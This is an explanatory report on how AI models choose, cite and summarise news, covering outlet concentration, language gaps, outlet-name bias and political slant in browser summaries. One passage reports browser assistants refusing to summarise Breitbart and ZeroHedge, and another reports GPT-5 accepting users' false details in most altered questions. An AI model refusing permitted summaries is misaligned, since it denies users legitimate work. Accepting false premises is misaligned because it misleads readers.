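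The panel's average also shows only which articles best meet four written criteria, not which of them belongs at the top of a morning digest. Several of the criteria amount to counting sources or checking for a byline. Averaging also removes the unusual preferences of individual editors, including an editor who sees something in a story that colleagues have missed.

The models differed from the editors in some consistent ways. They tended to give lower scores for diversity, perhaps because the text did not always state that a community was under-reported. A fixed threshold based on the editors' scores would then screen out some of the stories that the diversity criterion is meant to promote. In the published lists, six of the eight models put article 28 in their top five, although the editors did not, and seven left out article 1, which the editors had included. Taking a vote among several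 models would have repeated both differences.

### Vague promises and concrete results

Editors also choose among leads that are not yet stories. Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, built a tool to help with this on one narrow beat, the use of generative AI in newsrooms. The tool used a model to list each use of AI described in trade press articles. The model then rated each use from 1 to 5 for newsworthiness, based on its relevance to current issues, its impact, its potential for controversy and whether a general audience would understand it. The last criterion counted double.

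Three of the researchers first went through 20 articles by hand, found 75 uses of AI and rated them. They hardly agreed on the ratings, even though they worked together and knew the beat well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree, ranged from 0.03 to 0.29 across the pairs.

Five OpenAI models then did the same work. o3 did best at finding the items with this set of instructions, identifying 72 of the 75 and wrongly including seven others. GPT-5 (August 2025 version), the newest model, found 60 and added 24 that the researchers had not counted. The models' ratings matched the average human score exactly for 14% to 46% of items and came within one point of it for 72% to 92%.

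The second range allows a one-point error, which is generous on a five-point scale, since a program that always answered 3 would be within a point of everything rated from 2 to 4. By squared error, which penalises large misses most, all five models did worse than a program that gave every item the average human score, partly because they tended to rate items higher than people did. The models' order of items was more useful than their scores, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.52 with the human average.

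The team then ran the tool with o3 on live news for a week. It processed 89 articles and extracted 274 items, and one of the researchers, a reporter on the beat, rated a random 20 of them. The average ratings were almost the same, 3.27 for the model and 3.47 for the reporter. On individual items, though, they gave the same rating only 27% of the time and came within a point 47% of the time. Comparing only the averages would have hidden this disagreement, because ratings that were too high offset others that were too low.

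In these disagreements, the model tended to overrate vague descriptions of new technology, such as "AI-driven investigative tools", which might become a story if someone found out more. It tended to underrate items about less impressive technology that had a real effect on a newsroom. In Norbridge, that would mean ranking a press release about "intelligent transport planning" above a report that a new rota had halved night-bus cancellations. The reporter wanted case studies, dates, costs and people to call, but the model's summaries often lacked them.

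One reporter's view of 20 items, on a system the reporter had helped build, is weak evidence of a general bias. The bias is worth testing for on other beats, since companies and government departments write many vague announcements. If models do favour such announcements, press offices will have a reason to write more of them.

The tool was still helpful as a first filter. The reporter also gave a 4 or 5 to half of the items the tool rated 4 or 5, and three of those were new to the reporter. A run took about 12 minutes and cost about 15 cents. When a reporter reads the list, an overrated item takes a minute of the reporter's time. If a chatbot applied the same preference to a reader's digest, the item would take a slot that could have gone to another story.

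### Inferring priorities from a homepage

Rating panels are small and artificial, but editors record their real choices every day in the layout of their homepages. A story at the top left with a large headline is one that somebody considered important. Spangher, Vu and colleagues (2025) use these layouts to study editorial judgement on a large scale in *Spatial Layouts in News Homepages Capture Human Preferences*. Their dataset, NewsHomepages, has about 363,000 snapshots of more than 3,000 news sites, taken twice a day between 2019 and 2024.

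Software finds the box that each article occupies on the page, and the researchers record, for each pair of neighbouring articles, which one has more space or a better position. They then train a small language model to predict from the articles' text, with authors' names and dates removed, which one the editors favoured. They use only neighbours because a lead story and an item at the foot of the page would be too easy to tell apart. The model learns from one outlet's choices at a time, so it roughly imitates that outlet's priorities.

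Layout is an imperfect guide to importance, so the researchers also asked three professional journalists to judge 100 pairs of New York Times articles. The journalists agreed with each other moderately well (a kappa of about 0.6). Agreement was much higher than in the news-discovery study, perhaps because choosing the more important of two stories is easier than scoring each one, and perhaps because newspaper journalists share a sense of what the New York Times considers important. One of the three, who had worked at the Times, agreed with the ranking implied by the layout on more than 80% of pairs.

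The comparison also showed that size alone is a misleading measure of news judgement. The researchers report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how often a program's positive answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. A model trained to predict which article took up more space scored 0.93 at that task but only 0.31 against the journalists' judgements. A model trained on position and size together scored 0.75 at its own task and 0.70 against the journalists' judgements. A large box may contain a long headline or a picture, so a study that counted only space would mostly measure page design rather than news judgement.

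Because each outlet had its own model, the researchers could compare the priorities of outlets that never cover exactly the same events. They had the models for nine outlets rank the same sets of articles. Right-leaning Fox News and left-leaning Mother Jones were among the pairs whose rankings agreed most, although they publish quite different material. This would fit the earlier finding that outlets with different politics share a preference for stories about crime and disaster.

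This finding is not secure, however. *NewsHomepages* (Welsh, Kaz and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, named Breitbart as the close match for Mother Jones. The models for the two right-leaning outlets were also among the weakest, with F1 scores of 0.39 for Fox News and 0.23 for Breitbart. Two models that have learned little about their outlets could still agree because they picked up the same superficial cues.

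The researchers also used the outlet models to rank ten years of policies from San Francisco's city council. The Weather Channel's model put environmental measures near the top and the Fox News model favoured public safety, though some other rankings looked random. Of 100 journalists who saw the results, 81% said they were impressed and would consider using such a system. No editors from these outlets ranked the policies, so the models' rankings can't be compared with theirs.

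A homepage's layout also reflects factors other than news judgement. Editors move stories in response to traffic, as the German site's editors did, and some sections just list the latest articles. Even so, layouts record a large number of decisions that editors made with real readers in mind, which the broadcasters' panel could not provide. An operator could use these layouts to check whether a model's selection resembles a particular newspaper's, and where it differs.

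### Written rules and learned taste

To make a model choose news as an editor would, an operator can write down the editor's criteria or train the model on the editor's past choices. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues measured how much of people's preferences written criteria fail to capture in seven fields, from mathematics to comedy. The journalism data cover which articles editors placed prominently on homepages and which press releases news outlets picked up.

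For each kind of choice, they built two predictors. One receives only scores on written criteria, which language models had proposed after looking at examples of chosen and rejected texts. The other also reads the text itself and learns directly from the choices. Both are versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The researchers measure each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly selected winner above a randomly selected loser. Guessing gives 0.5, so only the part above 0.5 counts as skill:

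> share that can be put into words = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC with criteria and text − 0.5)

If the criteria alone gave 0.67 and the full model 0.70, for example, the share would be 0.17 / 0.20, or 85%. The researchers estimated the share at 85% or more for journalism and between 61% and 85% for fields such as fiction and peer review. They also tried to remove irrelevant clues that the second predictor might have used, and estimated how much any criteria they had missed would add.

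A careful set of instructions can convey most of what the text of an article reveals about an editor's preferences. Across the seven fields, expert selections were easier to put into words than popular votes. But the 85% applies only to the part of editors' choices that the larger predictor could anticipate. Homepage placement also depends on what else happened that day and what competitors were running, neither of which is in the article.

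The remainder matters more for a digest than its size implies. Two people compared texts that only the full model rated highly with texts on which the two predictors agreed, and found that those favored only by the full model were often clearly written, surprising or original. One news example was a BBC article titled "Aphantasia: A life without mental images", about people who cannot picture things in their minds. A rule that would select this article is hard to write, even though its appeal to an editor is easy to see. When Spangher and colleagues gave written criteria more weight in their 2026 models, the models lost more of this unwritten part of human preference. A digest that follows a checklist may therefore meet every criterion and still leave out stories that readers would have shared with friends.

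Training a model on editors' past choices would keep more of that judgement, but it would also copy their other habits. A model trained on homepages would learn to rank a murder above a heart-disease study and some missing people above others, and there would be no written rule for anyone to inspect or dispute.

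## Choosing which outlets to draw on

The editor in the Norbridge example had little choice of source for the fare story, which came either from the site's own reporter or from a wire service. A chatbot answering a question about the same vote can use any page its search finds, including pages from the regional site, a national paper, Wikipedia or the council's press office. It therefore chooses between outlets, which newspaper readers mostly do for themselves when they decide which paper to read.

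### Fewer outlets than Google News

Minici and colleagues asked GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the latest news on 24 topics every evening from 15 to 21 May 2025. The topics included the Gaza war, US tariffs, same-sex marriage and sea-level rise. All three models are now several generations old. The researchers also looked up the same topics on Google News and kept the first ten results.

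| System | Links in the week | Different sites, all topics | Outlets per topic (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 291 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 117 | 15.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 157 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 1,657 | 127 | 11.1 |

GPT-4o-Mini gave almost as many links as Google News but drew them from little more than half as many outlets on an average topic. Claude also used fewer outlets than Google News, and both differences were statistically significant. Gemini used fewer too, but that difference could plausibly be due to chance. Gemini returned only about five links per answer, although the instructions asked for ten. It repeated outlets less than Google News did relative to the number of links, but outlets have fewer chances to recur in a short list. Adjusting for the number of links did not change the researchers' conclusions.

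Counting outlets doesn't show how evenly a system uses them. For that, Minici and colleagues used the Gini index, which economists developed to measure inequality of income:

> G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of outlets, xᵢ is the number of links to outlet i, and x̄ is the average number of links per outlet. The double sum compares every outlet with every other and counts each pair twice. Suppose a system gives twelve links to four outlets. If each outlet gets three, all the differences are zero and so is the index. If one outlet gets nine and the others get one each, three pairs differ by eight. Counted twice, these differences add up to 48. The denominator is 2 × 16 × 3 = 96, so the index is 0.5. The index approaches 1 when there are many outlets and one of them gets nearly all the links.

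The index doesn't count outlets that never appear. A system that gave six links each to two outlets would also score zero, so a low score is a good sign only if the system uses many outlets. GPT-4o-Mini used the fewest outlets per topic, and it was the only model that divided its links among outlets significantly more unequally than Google News did.

These choices were fairly stable. The researchers put ten topics to GPT-4o-Mini repeatedly and compared the answers using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of links two answers share divided by the number of distinct links across both. The median was 0.8, roughly what two lists of ten links would score if they shared nine. The model's choice of outlets was therefore mostly bias in the statistical sense, with some noise. Describing the reader as old or young, rich or poor, male or female, or left-wing or right-wing made no significant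 difference to the results for any of the models.

The audit used artificial requests, but *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) found similar concentration in real ones. The data came from about 24,000 conversations, held between March and May 2025 on a site where people compare AI search products. About 9% of the 366,087 links in the answers led to news outlets, and a small number of outlets received a disproportionate share of those. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most often, Google's cited the Indian site indiatimes.com, and Perplexity's cited the BBC.

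A chatbot user may still see more outlets than a newspaper reader, since a newspaper normally draws on one newsroom and a few agencies. But newspaper readers know which paper they are reading and may know its politics. To spot a chatbot's preferences, a user would have to notice over many answers that the same few outlets keep appearing.

### Political lean and reliability

Using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, Minici and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Mini and Claude linked to more right-leaning outlets than Google News did, while Gemini linked to slightly more left-leaning ones. But Yang found that the news links of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all leaned left.

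The two findings are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Yang used scores based on the party registration of the Twitter users who shared each outlet's articles, so an outlet that Democrats and Republicans share equally falls in the middle. Minici and colleagues measured the distance from Google News, which leans left, so a model can be to its right and still be left of centre. Yang also cites an audit by Jaidka and Furniturewala, who sent more than 80,000 queries about 11 countries to a search tool built on GPT-4o and found it slightly less left-leaning than Google News.

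Google News is an algorithm, so the audit compares software with other software, and no human editor picked ten articles on the same topics for comparison. Google News also has its own rules about what counts as news. Wikipedia never appeared in its results, for example, so every link to Wikipedia counted as a departure from the baseline. Gemini was closest to Google News on most measures, perhaps because the same company makes both. Another model might have looked the most neutral if the baseline had been a different search engine.

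All three models gave less prominence to the New York Times and the Guardian than Google News did. Gemini gave more to Anadolu Agency, Turkey's state-run news service. Claude often linked to the White House, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and campaigning organisations such as Human Rights Watch. Linking directly to an official source avoids a newspaper's slant, but it also leaves out the reporter, who might have asked about what was missing from the press release.

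Human journalists also rely heavily on officials, and models may have learned to do the same. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models pairs of conflicting facts attributed to governments, newspapers, social media users or other individuals. Eleven favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. This preference is often sensible, but in a case like the Los Angeles police shooting it would lead a model to favour the police department's account over a witness's.

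Whether Claude's outlets were more reliable than those on Google News depends on the rating used. Media Bias/Fact Check graded them slightly less reliable, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Wikipedia's editors maintain a list that rated them more reliable, along with those of the other two models. The lists may disagree partly because they cover different outlets. The published statistics imply that Media Bias/Fact Check had grades for about 4,700 of the 5,446 links, while Wikipedia's list covered only about 3,050. A system that links to many obscure sites will look better on a list that leaves them out. GPT-4o-Mini's outlets were rated more reliable than Google News's on both lists, so that result is more secure.

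### Hindi news through English sources

A model can only choose among the pages its search finds, and the search works better for some parts of the world than for others. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they took new articles from six BBC services, for the US and Canada, French-speaking Africa, and readers of Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A model turned these into 2,100 multiple-choice questions about specific details, each with five options and in the language of the article. The researchers put every question to Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini, with web search on.

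The chatbots averaged between 89% and 91% correct for five of the services but only 79% for Hindi. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, with scores ranging from 90% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55% for GPT-4o mini. All these scores are somewhat inflated because the questions were multiple choice. When the chatbots had to write their own answers to one day's questions in April, their overall accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

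One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article behind the question gave 7%. GPT-5 answered 10%, citing a website it had found, and English-language shipping sources do give figures of 10% to 12%. The model interpreted the question correctly but relied on a different source.

This kind of mistake was common. Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to classify all 1,497 errors. In 39% of them, the search had found nothing useful, and in another 33% it had found a page on the right subject with different details. Only 3% came from misreading a correct source. Search also helped less in Hindi, raising GPT-5's accuracy by only 15 percentage points on the Hindi questions, compared with 31 on the US and Canada ones.

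When a search fails, the chatbot usually answers anyway, from the closest page it has. This leads to a regional bias because searches fail most often for local events that few well-indexed sites cover, such as an accident in a village or a decision by a district office. The replacement is then likely to be a page from a large English-language site, so readers of Hindi get an outsider's version of their own news. The errors would be mostly noise if searches failed equally often everywhere and the replacement pages came from all over the web.

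The citations fit this explanation. English Wikipedia was the most-cited site in answers to Hindi questions, with 3.1% of the links, while the Hindi news site Aaj Tak had 2.2%. But English Wikipedia was also among the top three sites for Arabic, Russian and Turkish, and the chatbots did almost as well in those languages as in English, so English sources alone can't account for the Hindi gap. The researchers suspect that another cause is search engines indexing pages in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, less thoroughly.

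Other causes may have widened the gap. The researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a reader in Delhi would get. BBC Hindi also published more local, transport and education stories, on which the chatbots did worse in every language. Comparing stories on the same topic narrowed the gap but did not close it. The test also judged answers by whether they matched the BBC article, but the 10% figure for Indian sailors may be accurate for another year or another definition of a sailor.

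Differences between languages also occur within one country. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports significant gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions about the US midterm elections, based on an analysis of about 152,000 answers.

### Blocked crawlers and licensing deals

Every question in the test by Suzgun and colleagues came from a BBC article, but GPT-5 cited the BBC in only 0.2% of its answers, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini never cited it. Grok 4 cited it the most of the six chatbots, in 28.5% of its answers. The BBC tells AI companies' crawlers to stay off its site and has threatened legal action against Perplexity. If a company follows those instructions, its chatbot will cite the BBC less, however good its search is. Suzgun and colleagues think Grok's higher figure may be due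 more to looser compliance than to better engineering.

Claude still answered 90% of the questions correctly, so other sites must have carried most of the same facts. In such cases the BBC loses the credit and the visit, and the reader gets the story secondhand. Suzgun and colleagues report that the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, found no BBC links in ChatGPT's answers about UK news.

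Contracts can have the opposite effect. Minici and colleagues compiled a list of 68 outlets with publicly documented partnerships with OpenAI. GPT-4o-Mini, an OpenAI model, ranked these outlets higher than the other systems did and gave them a larger share of its links. Both differences were statistically significant.

This could have happened without OpenAI telling the model to favour its partners. A contract may give OpenAI's search the full text of articles that other companies can't read, which would make those articles easier to find and use. Or OpenAI may have signed contracts with outlets that its search already used heavily. The Guardian announced a partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, yet in May GPT-4o-Mini still gave it less prominence than Google News did. Comparing the same outlets before and after they signed would separate these explanations better than comparing different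 companies' models.

Newsrooms have a similar arrangement with wire services. A newspaper that subscribes to the Associated Press prints a lot of AP copy and little from agencies it doesn't pay. But readers can see the agency's name on the article, while few chatbot users know which publishers have contracts with the chatbot's developer.

When good news outlets restrict crawlers, chatbots may also rely more on outlets that allow crawling. State outlets don't depend on subscriptions, so they have less reason than commercial papers to keep crawlers out. According to *voters are using ai to fact check*, the evaluation company Forum AI found that about 15% of chatbot answers cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet, and 35% did for questions on foreign policy. Some of those links may have been appropriate, since an answer about Beijing's position can reasonably cite Chinese state media.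 But Claude also cited China's Global Times when asked what form of government the United States has.

### Five models on the same Senate races

The most recent evidence on what models look up comes from the US midterms. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five leading models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races every day from 17 October to 3 November. They collected more than 15,750 answers and recorded each model's searches and citations.

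The models differed first in what they searched for. Claude looked up polls for 30% of its answers and the candidates' positions for 6%. Gemini and GPT mostly looked up positions and rarely polls, while Grok searched for the candidates, the issues and how to vote. A voter who used Claude was therefore more likely to read about who was ahead. Critics have long faulted human election coverage for the same focus.

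About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to candidates' campaign sites. More than half of Claude's citations were to news. Claude also often cited Wikipedia and polls, but almost never government or campaign sites. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, more often than any site that averages polls.

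These patterns are nearly the reverse of those from May 2025. Minici and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Mini used the largest share of news sites and that Claude stood out for its links to government bodies. However, one audit asked for the latest articles and the other asked about an election, and the companies had replaced their models several times in between. Either way, an operator can't assume that a model's habits in one audit will carry over to another kind of question or to the next version.

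Each model also cited a different news outlet most often. GPT's was the Associated Press, Claude's was Yahoo, Gemini's was the public broadcaster PBS, and Grok's was the New York Times. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when answering the same question on the same day. This low overlap overstates how much their information differed, because Yahoo mostly republishes other organisations' articles, so two models can cite different sites but repeat the same agency's report.

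Wikipedia plays a larger role in AI answers than in a newsroom, where editors normally treat it as a starting point. States United's *AI and Elections* found that it supplied 12.3% of 3,481 links in AI answers to voters' questions and dominated the links in answers about candidates. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and a page on a minor candidate may be weeks out of date.

A reader's mistake can also misdirect the search. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in some of their US and Canada questions, for instance asking about the death of Jesse Jackson Jr. when his father was the one who had died. GPT-5 accepted the false detail in 64% of these questions and Gemini 3 Pro in 20%. Suzgun and colleagues say the models look for evidence that fits the user's version of events. An editor who receives a tip with the wrong name has usually followed the story closely enough to notice.

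### The effect of an outlet's name

Once the search has returned its pages, the model sees which outlet published each one. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether the name alone changes how a model judges an article. They asked models to label political articles as left, centre or right, first with no outlet named and then with the same text attributed to each of nine outlets, including the Guardian, BBC News and Breitbart. They coded the labels as −1, 0 and 1 and calculated the shift:

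> d(o,a) = f(o,a) − f(none,a)

Here f(o,a) is the label the model gives article a when the text names outlet o, and f(none,a) is its label with no outlet. Suppose a model labels a plain report on a tax bill centre, or 0, when no outlet is named. If it changes the label to right, or 1, when told the report comes from Breitbart, the shift is 1 − 0 = 1. If the Guardian's name changes the label to left, or −1, the shift is −1 − 0 = −1. The article's words are the same each time, so the name must have caused the difference. If Breitbart's name moved three articles in ten one step to the right and didn't change the others, its average shift would be 0.3.

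All six main models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, shifted their labels towards the outlet's known politics. Larger models generally shifted more than smaller ones from the same family. Invented outlet names also shifted the labels. Qwen 2.5's labels moved 0.36 to the right on average when the article carried an invented name designed to sound right-wing. The labels therefore depend on a name's connotations as well as on anything the models have learned about a real outlet.

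In a collection where people had rated each article separately, showing models the outlet's name changed their labels for near-neutral articles much more often than for highly partisan ones. The three-step scale could explain some of this, because an article already labeled "right" can't move any further right. But some models gave the two groups almost the same average label when they saw no outlet, and the neutral articles still shifted more. This is a problem for a news digest, since a lot of ordinary reporting is close to neutral.

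The name also affected summaries. Park and Kim had five of the models summarise 450 articles with and without an outlet's name, then used software to classify how positively or negatively each summary treated the people and organisations in it. The share treated positively changed by 5 to 8 percentage points on average, and the share treated negatively by 12 to 16, but these figures don't show whether the shares rose or fell. Some of the change may be noise, because the researchers' settings left a little randomness in the wording. In a small follow-up with ten articles, four out of five human readers more often than not saw a different political stance between summaries when only the outlet given to the model had changed.

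An outlet's name can also determine which article a reader sees. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, had 12 mostly small models choose among three articles on each of 3,855 events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist articles more strongly when the outlets' names were visible. When the researchers swapped the names, the choices shifted with them, so the models chose a right-leaning article more often when it carried a left-leaning outlet's name. This may account for part of the left lean that Yang found in real citations. In a live product, though, the search engine has already narrowed the set of articles before the model chooses.

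Reacting to an outlet's name is sometimes reasonable. Editors trust some outlets more than others because of their record, and a model that ignored reputation would treat a careful newspaper and a hoax site alike. But reputation is a poor reason to change one's view of an article's politics when the full text is available. Some browser assistants have gone further and refused to summarise Breitbart and ZeroHedge. Names are also easy to fake. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when given its full name but only 53% when given its X handle, so it might choose an impostor with a convincing name more often than the real organisation under an unfamiliar one.

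In the test by Khan and colleagues, telling the models not to favour any source hardly helped and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Park and Kim had more success with long instructions that GPT-4.1 wrote and revised over several rounds. These told the model to stay neutral and work through the evidence in the article before choosing a label. With Qwen 2.5, the shifts stopped matching the outlets' politics but remained almost as large, so the instructions seem to have turned the bias into noise rather than removed it. With Gemma 2, the shifts became much smaller but matched the outlets' politics about as closely as before.

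Removing the outlet's name is more direct. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in three domains on search tasks such as shopping, booking hotels and finding research papers. Hiding an item's source weakened the models' preferences. So did supplying missing details about the item, which suggests that models rely on reputation partly to make up for missing information. A news product could hide the outlet's name while the model judges an article's slant or summarizes it, and show the name when the model decides whether to believe the report.

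## Political slant in model summaries compared with the source articles

When a reader asks the browser to summarise an open article, the story and the outlet are already fixed, so the model can only change how the story reads. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) compared 41,331 such summaries with their source articles.

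### An audit of three browsers

The researchers sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 US outlets, all published between January 2024 and June 2025. They used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings to choose five outlets on the left (including MSNBC and the New York Times), five near the centre (including Reuters) and five on the right (including Fox News and the Wall Street Journal). In February and March 2026, a program opened each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, and requested the standard summary. All three browsers produced a usable summary for 13,777 of the articles. These summaries reflect both the model and whatever hidden instructions each company gives it, and the test can't separate the two effects.

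To measure accuracy, the team had GPT-5.5 split each summary into sentences and check each one against the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Edge's summaries were the most accurate, with 88.3% of sentences supported, followed by Comet's with 83.4% and Chrome's with 76.6%. An outlet's politics made no significant difference to accuracy, and the two outlets whose articles were summarized least accurately were Fox News and the Guardian. Audits by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union found worse results, but the chatbots in those audits had to find and combine sources themselves.

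Summaries were about ten sentences long, so a rate of 2.5% means roughly one contradicted sentence in every four summaries. Most of the mistakes were small. A team member read 90 summaries and found 163 sentences that the article contradicted or didn't fully support. Only nine contained an invented claim, and 38 were unverifiable because the browser had added correct background or picked up text from elsewhere on the page. But 51 credited a statement or action to the wrong person. One article on planned immigration raids in Chicago attributed the number of agents and the pre-dawn start to a single rights advocate, while the summary attributed them to local officials as well. This kind of error makes an advocate's claims look officially backed, and readers can't notice it without opening the article.

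### How many articles changed their slant

For political slant, GPT-5.2 scored every article and every summary on a five-point scale from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right). It placed 2,919 articles on the left, 2,477 on the right and 8,381 at zero. Averaged over the three browsers, 28.3% of the left-leaning articles and 33.3% of the right-leaning ones received a less slanted summary, while 94.7% of the neutral articles received a neutral one. In numbers of articles, this comes to

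> towards neutral: 0.283 × 2,919 + 0.333 × 2,477 ≈ 1,650
>
> away from neutral: (1 − 0.947) × 8,381 ≈ 440

or nearly four articles moved towards neutral for every one moved away. Xia and colleagues' headline rates, 30.8% for reduced slant and 2.6% for introduced slant, suggest a ratio closer to twelve to one. Part of the difference is that neutral articles are more common, so a small percentage of them is still a lot of articles. The rest comes from how the researchers calculated the 2.6%. It is the average of two rates, one for neutral articles that came out leaning left and one for those that came out leaning right. A neutral article can go either way, so its chance of acquiring a slant is the sum of the two rates, 5.3%.

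The browsers also differ greatly, which the averages don't show. The label counts show what a reader of all 13,777 texts would have seen in each case.

| | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning | Left-leaning texts per right-leaning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 2,919 | 8,381 | 2,477 | 1.2 |
| Edge summaries | 2,182 | 10,303 | 1,292 | 1.7 |
| Chrome summaries | 2,294 | 9,350 | 2,133 | 1.1 |
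| Comet summaries | 2,666 | 8,642 | 2,469 | 1.1 |

Comet toned down about a fifth of the slanted articles but, judging from the counts, also added slant to roughly 700 neutral ones, so its summaries included only 261 more neutral texts than the source articles did. Edge removed far more slant than the others, but unevenly. Its summaries were more neutral than the originals for 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. As a result, Edge's summaries included fewer slanted texts than the articles did, but a larger share of those slanted texts leaned left. Edge therefore reduced bias if bias is measured article by article, but increased it if bias is measured by how evenly the slanted texts split between left and right.

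When summaries of neutral articles did have a slant, it usually matched the outlet's. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% received right-leaning summaries and 1% received left-leaning ones. For left-leaning outlets, 6% received left-leaning summaries and almost none received right-leaning ones. Articles that went against their outlet's politics were also more likely to lose their slant. Browser assistants toned down 62% of the right-leaning articles in left-leaning outlets, compared with 42% of those in centrist outlets. Both patterns would fit Park and Kim's finding that an outlet's name affects how a model treats an article, since a browser assistant normally sees which outlet's page is open. Xia and colleagues note that the articles may differ in ways the labels don't capture.

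### Praise and criticism of the two parties

GPT-5.2 also labelled each text's treatment of Democrats and of Republicans as favourable, neutral or hostile. The browsers were more likely to soften favourable treatment of Republicans than favourable treatment of Democrats or hostile treatment of either party.

| Treatment in the article | Articles | Softened (average) | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
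| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% | 24% | 24% | 20% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% | 37% | 33% | 30% |

Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles and their 60 summaries to see whether this was political bias. They concluded that the source articles were at least partly responsible. Writers often convey praise through positive framing and one-sided quotation, which a summary can easily drop. Hostility tends to come with substantive criticism, and a summary without it would miss the point of the article. They also noticed that criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in an article praising Republicans, whereas articles hostile to Republicans were mostly about criticizing them.

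The browsers softened praise of Democrats about as often as criticism of them, at 34.9% and 33.3%. If praise were simply easier to drop than criticism, they should have softened the praise more often. The side-theme explanation could account for the similar rates, because it would make criticism of Democrats unusually easy to drop as well. To support it, the researchers report that 27% of the articles hostile to Democrats also favoured Republicans, while 14% of those hostile to Republicans also favoured Democrats.

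Those two percentages allow a rough check. Suppose the browsers treat the parties alike and soften hostility at one rate, *m*, in articles that also praise the other party, and at another rate, *s*, in the rest. The published averages then require

> 0.27m + 0.73s = 33.3%
>
> 0.14m + 0.86s = 22.6%

The solution is *m* ≈ 93% and *s* ≈ 11%. Browsers would have to remove the criticism from nearly every mixed article, which is hard to believe given that they softened praise of Republicans only 41% of the time. The side themes can explain some of the gap between the parties, but probably not all of it, unless the labels missed many of these themes.

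There is more direct evidence of bias for Edge. Chrome and Comet softened praise at almost the same rate for both parties, but Edge softened it in 53% of the articles favouring Republicans and 37% of those favouring Democrats. Edge usually introduces a summary as "clear" and "concise", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of the articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats. Xia and colleagues accept that Edge may be biased here. An outsider can't tell whether the cause is Microsoft's instructions or the model's training.

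The asymmetry has surprisingly little effect on the total. Articles hostile to Republicans were so common that the browsers softened about 950 of them on average, compared with about 340 that favoured Republicans. In the original coverage, the surplus of hostile over favourable articles was 1,984 larger for Republicans than for Democrats. In the summaries, the difference was 2,094 for Edge, 1,902 for Comet and 1,764 for Chrome. The asymmetry most affects people who read articles sympathetic to Republicans, because the summaries change those articles more.

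A controlled test would change only the politician in each article. Zhou and Tan did this with earlier summarisers in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (2023), swapping Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's names in news articles. The summaries changed in consistent ways, for instance by giving Trump less prominence than Biden in the same text. Running that test in Edge would prevent differences between real articles about the two parties from affecting the comparison.

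### The judge and the missing outlets

All of these results depend on GPT-5.2's labels. Two people labelled 25 of the articles and their 75 summaries to check them. GPT-5.2's slant labels matched one person's in 80% of cases, and the two people's labels matched each other in 79%, so the model was about as reliable as a second person. Most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the scale. A sample of 25 articles is too small to show whether the model makes more mistakes in one political direction. Microsoft also built Copilot, the assistant in Edge, largely on OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 is an OpenAI model too and may treat similar wording as neutral, which would make Edge's summaries look less slanted than they are.

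Random errors by the judge matter less than one might expect from the 80% figure. If GPT-5.2 labelled the same unchanged articles twice, it would mistakenly change some labels from slanted to neutral and about as many from neutral to slanted. Such errors inflate both the 1,650 and the 440, but they wouldn't produce the difference of about 1,200 between them. A systematic error could produce that difference. Summaries give the judge less evidence of slant than full articles do, so some may look neutral just because they are short. Labelling human-written summaries of the same length would show how much this matters.

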